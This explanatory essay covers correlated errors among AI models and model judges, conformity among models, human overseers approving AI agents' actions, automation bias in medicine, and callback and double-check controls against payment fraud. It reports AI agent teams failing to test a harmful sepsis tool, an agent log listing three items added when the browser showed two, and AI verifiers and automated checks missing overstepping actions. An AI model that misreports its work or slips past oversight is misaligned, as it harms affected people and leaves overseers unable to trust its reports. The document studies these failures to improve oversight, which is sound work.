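The effective number of votes can rise as a group's decisions get worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied model judges (models that assess other models' work). They altered the answer key so that a group of judges with a similar bias were wrong together more often. As the altered share increased to 20%, the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable. When part of a panel fails together and the rest does not, the average correlation across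 all pairs can fall, which raises the effective number of votes.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses the same measure for three models that answer questions about images, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar measure for 15 models.

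| Source | Models | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* | 3 | 64% to 74% | 26% to 27% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 87% | Not reported |

Some of this overlap would occur even among independent models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But a shared mistake misleads an overseer just as much, whatever caused it.

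More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. On Helm, two models' agreement on wrong answers was about five percentage points higher when one of them was one standard deviation more accurate, but only about two points higher when they had the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, even though it compared each model only with models from other developers.

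### Panels of model judges

A model judging another model's answers tends to mark mistakes as correct when it makes the same mistakes itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

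Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. In one task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by between two and seven percentage points.

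Hossain and colleagues asked judges which of two responses was better. The next table compares panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 3.8 | 63% | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
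| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run. The panel of ten has more than twice as many effective votes as the GPT, Claude and Grok panel but is far less accurate, partly because ties counted as wrong. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's agreement adds to one member's answer, not which panel to trust.

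Agreement among the three leading models adds little evidence that they are right, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have that correlation, they will be wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agree, compared with 8% for a single judge and less than 1% for two independent judges who agree.

It may be more useful to find more accurate models than more varied ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

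Both accept it = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept. If each model accepts 30% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 17% of false claims will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 7%.

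Those two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family and from different families. They used one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

In the worst reported case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The claims came in pairs, with exactly one true claim in each, so a model that accepted everything would have been wrong half the time. An overseer whose agent usually proposes sound payments would see a much lower rate.

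### Why models share mistakes

Some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that the labels of ten people, drawn independently for each question, counted as only four to six votes. Nobody in that calculation influenced anyone else, so the shortfall reflects differences between the questions. The nine models counted as just over two votes, and question difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between their accuracy and that of independent judges.

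A faulty answer key can also make models look more alike than they are, because every model that gives the right answer seems to make the same mistake. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of questions, which is close to the rate of faulty labels earlier reviewers found. Faulty keys matter more as models improve. If a judge appears to be wrong 8% of the time and the key is wrong 4% of the time, up to half of the judge's apparent errors could be correct answers.

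Shared training data is a likely cause of the genuine errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a popular misconception can end up in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this overlap, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture, explains correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The problem is probably smaller than those figures suggest. If three forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error, though each may have judged the evidence well.

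Averaging does not remove a mistake that every model shares. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Averaging their estimates barely reduced the bias, though it would have shrunk it almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent.

Developers also build new models by adapting existing ones or training on their answers, and the new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions and chose the same wrong option in 99.9% of those cases. A customer checking one against the other would have caught almost none of these errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

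A shared prompt can link errors too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's answers to different questions showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together when the model produced them independently. The tendency appeared when every question in a run came with the same worked examples. But on one of their datasets, Hossain and colleagues found that judges prompted in the same style had no more errors in common than judges prompted in different styles.

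A false document could be worse than any of these. Suppose three models reviewing a change to a supplier's bank details all read the same forged invoice. They might have entirely different training and almost never make the same mistake on a benchmark, yet all approve the payment because the invoice looks genuine. The average correlation between their errors on a benchmark would not reveal this risk, because the shared error comes from the forged invoice in this particular case.

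### When models see one another's answers

Models can also lose their independence by talking to each other. In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues reported an experiment similar to Asch's with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered questions after seeing seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the models switched to the peers' answer, and varied the information they had about the peers.

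| Supposed peers | Adopted the peers' wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% |
| AI systems, like the model itself | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Same arbitrary colour group as the model | 16.4% |
| Other arbitrary colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed members of their own group more often, even when the groups differed only by colour. The difference between how often they followed humans and how often they followed unlabelled peers was not statistically significant.

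An ally who gave the correct answer did not protect the models as one had protected Asch's participants. Averaged across all group types, models adopted their own group's wrong answer 16.7% of the time with no ally and 16.4% with an ally from that group. An ally from the other group increased the rate to 21.4%. So adding an outside model to a discussion as a critic could make the others more likely to adopt their group's wrong answer if they know the critic is an outsider.

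Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership. Even without reasoning, the models usually resisted the group. Many current systems reason by default, so the figures without reasoning may overstate how easily they give in. The experiment tested only wrong majorities, and Soffer and colleagues cite research in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

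When a model gives in to the others, it makes a mistake and also removes the disagreement that would have given an overseer a reason to look.

### Agents in teams check less

Agents that work together may never give an opinion on the finished result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a tool that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

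With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's tools than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

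Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete tool, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. On average across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only four points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They explained much less of the gap on the news task.

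Another model read the transcripts and recorded these behaviours. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it looked for, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The experiments also used only Claude models.

Peer review did not reliably help, whether a reviewer only had to approve every programmer's work or was also told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with permission to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level, and mostly did the same for teams on the news task.

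An overseer who saw that these teams had approved every part could easily assume that somebody had tested the whole. The teams were not conforming to a wrong answer, and their approvals may have been correct for the parts they reviewed.

### The case for using agreement

Agreement among models is often a sign that they are right, even when their errors are correlated. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. When any judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The unanimous answers were much less reliable than they would have been from independent judges, but an overseer with time to check only some of the answers would still do well to start with those on which the judges disagreed.

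Voting also protects people who don't know which model is best. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on that task, but it beat the average member by more than four points, and identifying the best member requires a set of questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues tried more elaborate ways of combining votes on eight sets of factual claims, and none improved on a simple majority. But when models differ widely in accuracy, the majority can do worse than the best model. On Colombian law, the majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time.

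Repeated answers from a single model are a weaker signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, which had answered each question 50 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. This relationship was weak for science questions with four options and stronger for mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers. When the largest version gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can still give the same wrong answer consistently.

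Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data, and disagreement as strong evidence that something is worth checking. In that project, the researchers tried a second model for cost reasons, and its disagreement with the first exposed a faulty translation they had already accepted.

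A second model can also catch errors that the first one makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how unlikely the first model's answer was under a second model's probabilities. On a test of general knowledge, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59.

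However, comparing models reveals a mistake only when their answers differ. Two judges like the leading ones above, each right 92% of the time and with a correlation of 0.56, would disagree on about 6.5% of yes-or-no questions, and one of them would be wrong each time. A person who checked only those questions would catch about 40% of each judge's mistakes and miss the other 60%, because both judges would get those questions wrong.

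## Do people who oversee AI agents face the same pressure?

Knowing that agreement between models is weak evidence helps only overseers who have the time and inclination to act on it. People who supervise AI often let harmful actions and wrong answers through even when only one system is involved, so fatigue and trust in a capable machine can explain much of the problem without any group consensus. No study appears to have tested whether approval from a second or third model makes an overseer less likely to check.

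### What the overseer sees

The most direct form of oversight is the permission prompt. An agent pauses before running a command, changing a file or sending data, and the overseer allows or refuses the action. Programmers also review code that one model wrote and another has already examined. Some respondents to a survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) described a need to "review the AI review".

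In other jobs, the overseer signs off finished work that comes with several automated checks. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case where such checks agreed and were wrong. The researchers took six evidence dossiers from computer-network tasks and made 24 altered copies, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation contradicted by a later one. The altered copies passed an automatic rule check, and two AI verifiers then accepted all 24. Anyone signing off one of these dossiers would have seen three approvals and no dissent, although nobody had staged the agreement. A simple program written to find those particular defects rejected every altered copy.

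### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't show how carefully users checked, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude Code proposed is more informative. It suggests that users read plans more attentively than permission prompts, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

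To measure vigilance, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

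Anthropic published this result to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Professional programmers might do better with their own code, but probably not by enough to eliminate the gap.

The results also show how little a human reviewer might add to the automatic check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). They had not seen the check's verdicts, so deference can't explain the overlap in what they missed. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both the testers and the check missed them.

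People can approve things they shouldn't even in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant.

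| Action beyond the user's request | Approved when people decided on everything | Approved after a model referred it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
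| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |

Participants approved 40% of these actions in the first group and 46% in the second. Yan did not test this difference, but there is no sign that people treated a referral as a warning. Some may have liked the idea of insurance, and participants were not spending their own money.

### What developers say about their own habits

Many developers who review code carefully still approve some of an AI agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer may therefore check the finished code closely after approving, with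 little review, a command that deleted a database.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and become more relaxed. This suggests that knowing about such problems isn't enough to make people careful, though the survey can't show that it makes them careless.

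Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About a third of those who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Others said they became more careful when a request was unexpected or would delete something.

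Many people eventually stop answering approval prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some have switched from approving each step to watching the work.

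*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do, as when a routine-looking command runs a script with other commands hidden inside.

### When the AI is wrong and the person is right

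Experiments in medicine test automation bias better because the researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a single AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%.

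Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Physicians offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered sound ones scored 85%.

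Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI.

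The results also depend on what the researchers count. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an AI system that cited medical sources for its answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. Those 17 cases were only about 2% of all 736 decisions. The 35% measures how well people resist bad advice, and the 2% measures how often bad advice did damage in this experiment.

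Seventeen is a small number, but physicians abandoned their own answer much more often when they thought at least one citation supported the AI's wrong answer. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with two of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported it. Physicians seem to have treated a supporting citation as a second opinion, even though the AI had chosen the source. But the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the wrong answer, so the cases where one seemed to may also have been harder.

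### Comparing the overseer with the fraud victim

Informational influence most clearly carries over to people who oversee AI agents. In the Japanese prediction experiment, people gave up correct answers far more often when three AI advisers opposed them than when one did. An overseer may likewise count several approvals as separate evidence without realising that they all depend on one source.

That source may be the agent's own account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that browses the web. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to an order, although the browser showed only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully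 improve their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Models that review the agent's work using the same log may miss the same errors.

The models themselves probably exert little normative influence, but managers and deadlines can. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said "I need to deliver this in 3 hours" to explain why they would ship the code without reading any of it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had more trouble monitoring agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. Approvals from several models might add to this pressure, but that is an inference.

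The experimental evidence on deadlines is less clear than the interviews. In the pathology study, time pressure did not change how often experts switched from a right judgment to a wrong one, but when they did switch, their estimates were further off under time pressure.

A false chief executive gives the clerk an instruction, whereas an agent asks the overseer for permission, so the overseer holds the formal authority. Overseers may still defer to expertise. The radiologists had seen the system get ten mammograms right, and nearly a third of Salerno and colleagues' survey respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Overseers may also defer to their employer. If the company bought the reviewing models and built them into its approval process, overruling them can feel like overruling the company.

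People who oversee AI agents may feel that they share responsibility with the reviewers. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from. After a crash that none of their options could have prevented, people with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

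An overseer who can approve or reject a proposal formally has two options. But people in the experiment who were given one option could also refuse it, and they rarely did, because refusing did nothing to save the drone. Rejecting a proposal that three models have approved may feel similar if the overseer has no time to find out what is wrong with it. This is a guess, because the experiment used one AI system that restricted choices, not several that endorsed the same choice.

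The biggest difference is what keeps people from checking. Secrecy stopped many fraud victims from consulting colleagues. An overseer can usually ask anyone, but the volume of requests and fatigue make checking harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument, although the testers who saw the most prompts may also have clicked fastest.

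| Link | Fraud victim | Overseer of agents | Evidence for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement seems like proof | Colleagues endorse a payment | Several models approve an action | Tested with AI advisers on prediction tasks, not with approval of agents' actions |
| Social cost of objecting | Senior people on a call | Managers and deadlines | Reported by developers; one experiment on time pressure had mixed results |
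| Authority | An executive gives an order | A system seems more capable | Tested in medicine with a single system; employer's influence is inference |
| Shared responsibility | Superiors seem to have decided | Reviewers have already approved | Tested with one AI that removed options; inference for several reviewers |
| Obstacle to checking | Secrecy and urgency | Volume and fatigue | Supported by surveys and one company's experiment |

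Studies of code review have not filled these gaps. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled research on automation bias among people who review AI-written code. The closest medical trial, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed physicians an accuracy rating averaged from three models. Because the rating appeared as a single traffic-light signal alongside another cue, the trial can't show how people respond to three separate approvals.

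### When deferring is right

The clerk's request was suspicious from the beginning, but most of what an agent proposes is legitimate, so an overseer who accepts most approved proposals without checking them isn't necessarily biased. Suppose that one proposed payment in a thousand is bad, and that three reviewing models unanimously approve 95% of the good payments and half of the bad ones. About one in 1,900 of the unanimously approved payments is then bad. For a $50,000 payment, skipping the check costs about $26 on average, roughly what ten minutes of the overseer's time might cost. For a $500,000 payment, it costs about $260, and the overseer should ring the supplier. These numbers are invented, and an overseer should assume that a change of bank details is much more likely to be bad than an ordinary payment.

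Human checking can also make decisions worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that cites an analysis of 106 experiments. Adding a person improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI alone was better. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in AI, and most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Still, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials in which physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advice corrected 110 of the physicians' decisions, while 23 went from right to wrong.

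However, a check that does better on average may still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users know best what they meant, so they are well placed to catch this kind of mistake. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

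A fraudster can also make reviewers agree by planting a forged invoice for the models to read. The overseer is then much closer to the clerk's position, and a low average rate of bad proposals should not reassure them much.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that edits code or pays suppliers usually falls outside that category. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training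 and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

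Making overseers aware of the risks may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice, and developers who knew about incidents were no more careful with approvals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* does report that warnings reduced people's tendency to pick up an AI's bias in simulated medical classification. But the tissue samples and diseases were fictitious, and the effect of a warning given before a short experiment may not last through months of routine approvals.

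The Act's approach also depends on overseers having enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. Faas and colleagues add that giving someone a choice with no real alternative should not count as oversight under the Act.

Article 14 requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because a second person who sees that the system and a colleague have already agreed on a match is in much the same position as Asch's participant.

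## Which checks hold up when everyone seems to agree?

Two people provide two checks only if neither relies on the other or on whoever made the request. A checker loses that independence by using a channel the requester controls, relying on evidence the requester supplied, or hearing other people's answers before forming their own. All three happened in the hypothetical clerk's video call, where the fraudster sent the invitation, provided every fact about the deal, and had the colleagues endorse it before the clerk had time to think.

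### Calling back

The standard way to check a request through a separate channel is to phone the person who supposedly made it, on a number the company already has. In May 2017 the FBI told companies to use previously known numbers for these calls, and an FBI notice (2024) still recommends a second channel for checking changes to account information. BOK Financial's advice to its customers, *Human behavior as a layer of defense in helping prevent ACH* (2026), adds that companies should log who verified a request, when, and what they confirmed.

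A fraudster has to control a telephone line as well as imitate a person to defeat a call-back. The Arup employee and the Singapore businessman each discovered the fraud by contacting the real organisation or official. Their cases show that a call can expose a staged meeting, but they don't show how often companies' routine call-backs do so.

The best figures on how well these controls work are based on opinion. AFP (2026), an association of finance professionals, asked 465 people who manage companies' payments which controls they used against email fraud and how well they thought each one worked.

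| Control | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior management sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties to a transfer | 42% | 52% |

Staff can still call a number that the fraudster supplied. One company in the AFP survey received an email with new bank details from someone posing as a client, and its staff confirmed them by phoning the number in that email. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to update the details correctly and the fraudster's account could not accept a second payment, which was sent by wire.

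Fraudsters can also change the phone number on file. The Atlanta Fed's *Call Center Phone Fraud* (2014) describes criminals who phoned call centres to change the call-back number on a customer's account. A company's supplier records have the same weakness, so a new phone number deserves as much suspicion as a new bank account, especially if both arrive together.

A clerk who calls the director on a known number should take reassurance from having dialled the right number, but very little from recognising the voice. SecureWorld's *FBI*, a trade press article, is only partly right to argue that voice cloning has made even these calls unreliable. A cloned voice helps a fraudster who places the call, but to receive the clerk's call to the director, the fraudster would also have to hijack or redirect the number.

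The hardest failure to prevent is when the person who answers the call is genuine but has been deceived, as Fideuram's chairman was. Checking his story meant calling the real chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo or the real law firm, because it supposedly came from them. A call-back should go to the person who supposedly made the original request, who may not be the person who passed it on.

A call takes only a few minutes if the director answers, but the company must be willing to delay the payment when the director is on a plane.

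### Testing the person on the screen

In 2024 the Hong Kong government passed on police advice to ask the other person on a suspicious video call to turn their head, and to use the content of the conversation to test whether they are genuine. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup meeting, because a recording can't respond. That year a Ferrari executive also reportedly stopped an attempted fraud by asking a caller who sounded like the chief executive which book he had just recommended.

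Both tests still take place on the fraudster's channel, and the first is becoming less useful as live face-swapping improves. Questions work only if the fraudster doesn't know the answers. In AFP's survey, 39% of organisations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted, so a fraudster may well have read about last week's project meeting. A passcode agreed in person is harder to discover, but people forget codes, and a company has to replace them when someone leaves.

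A wrong or evasive answer is therefore a good reason to stop, while a right answer is not a good enough reason to pay.

### Delays and permission to object

In 2017, the FBI also advised companies to hold requests for international transfers for an extra period while checking them. AFP similarly recommends setting standard turnaround times for payments and closely examining anything presented as an emergency. A delay gets the clerk away from the group and gives them time to make a phone call, but it doesn't verify the request by itself. The finance director in the 2025 Singapore case still paid the day after his video call. Delays also hold up legitimate deals, some of which have real deadlines.

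Acting quickly helps victims even after they have sent the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that in 2025 its recovery team handled 3,574 incidents involving fraudulent transfers within the United States. Victims had sent $833 million, and the team got 61% of it frozen. Arup's Rob Greig told the World Economic Forum that companies should rehearse their response to incidents in general, so that everyone knows their role. A clerk who has to find out whom to call loses time in which a bank could still freeze the money.

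A clerk who knows how to verify a request may still feel unable to question a chief executive. Explicit permission to challenge superiors is meant to remove that obstacle. The experiments on obedience provide indirect support for this measure, since people obeyed less when they could consult colleagues or heard a second authority disagree.

A rule requiring checks will probably work better than permission to make them. If a company requires a call-back for every new bank account, the clerk accuses nobody by making one, and the chief executive has agreed to it in advance. A rule also covers employees who have no doubts, as seems to have been the case at Fideuram. It should therefore depend on facts about the payment, such as its size, a new account or a demand for secrecy, rather than on the clerk's suspicion. The rule will fail if an executive complains about being checked and gets away with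 it, because staff will remember that next time.

### What the second approver needs to see

Another respondent to the AFP survey described a fraudster who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". The fraudster also asked for a change of bank details, and staff entered it before the treasury department could confirm it. Each approver may have examined the invoices carefully, but they had no reason to reject documents that came from the supplier's real address.

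A second approver should receive the original request, the contract and the supplier's existing bank record, and should not have attended the same call as the first. At least one piece of evidence should come from a separate source, such as a warehouse manager who can say whether the goods arrived. A fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox can forge the invoice and the covering letter but can't put the goods in the warehouse.

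This takes more of the second person's time than signing under a colleague's name. Senior sign-off, which 94% of the surveyed organisations use, is a limited check because in most of the company frauds, the fraudster was imitating the people whose approval the company would have sought.

### What hospitals found out about double-checking

Hospitals have tested second checks far more thoroughly than finance departments. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately checks the order, drug and dose. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as by holding up a syringe and asking whether it contains five milligrams.

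Almost all double-checks in one children's hospital were primed, meaning that the nurses shared information as they checked. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only about 1% of the checks were independent and 93% were primed. Mandatory double-checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors. Voluntary double-checks were associated with somewhat fewer and less serious errors, perhaps because nurses asked for a second check when they were unsure.

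These results are evidence against compulsory primed checks, but independent checks were too rare to assess. Earlier studies also left the effect of independent checks unclear. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, but only three reported whether and how they distinguished primed from independent checks. Of the review's three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy.

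Westbrook's team then ran a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses worked through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Each nurse sometimes checked alone and sometimes took part in a properly independent double-check.

| Nurses | Planted errors caught by a single check | Caught by an independent double-check |
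|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% |
| Under five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% |

Independent checking helped overall, but only the experienced nurses benefited. The small decline among the others could be due to chance. Each set of medicines took about five minutes longer.

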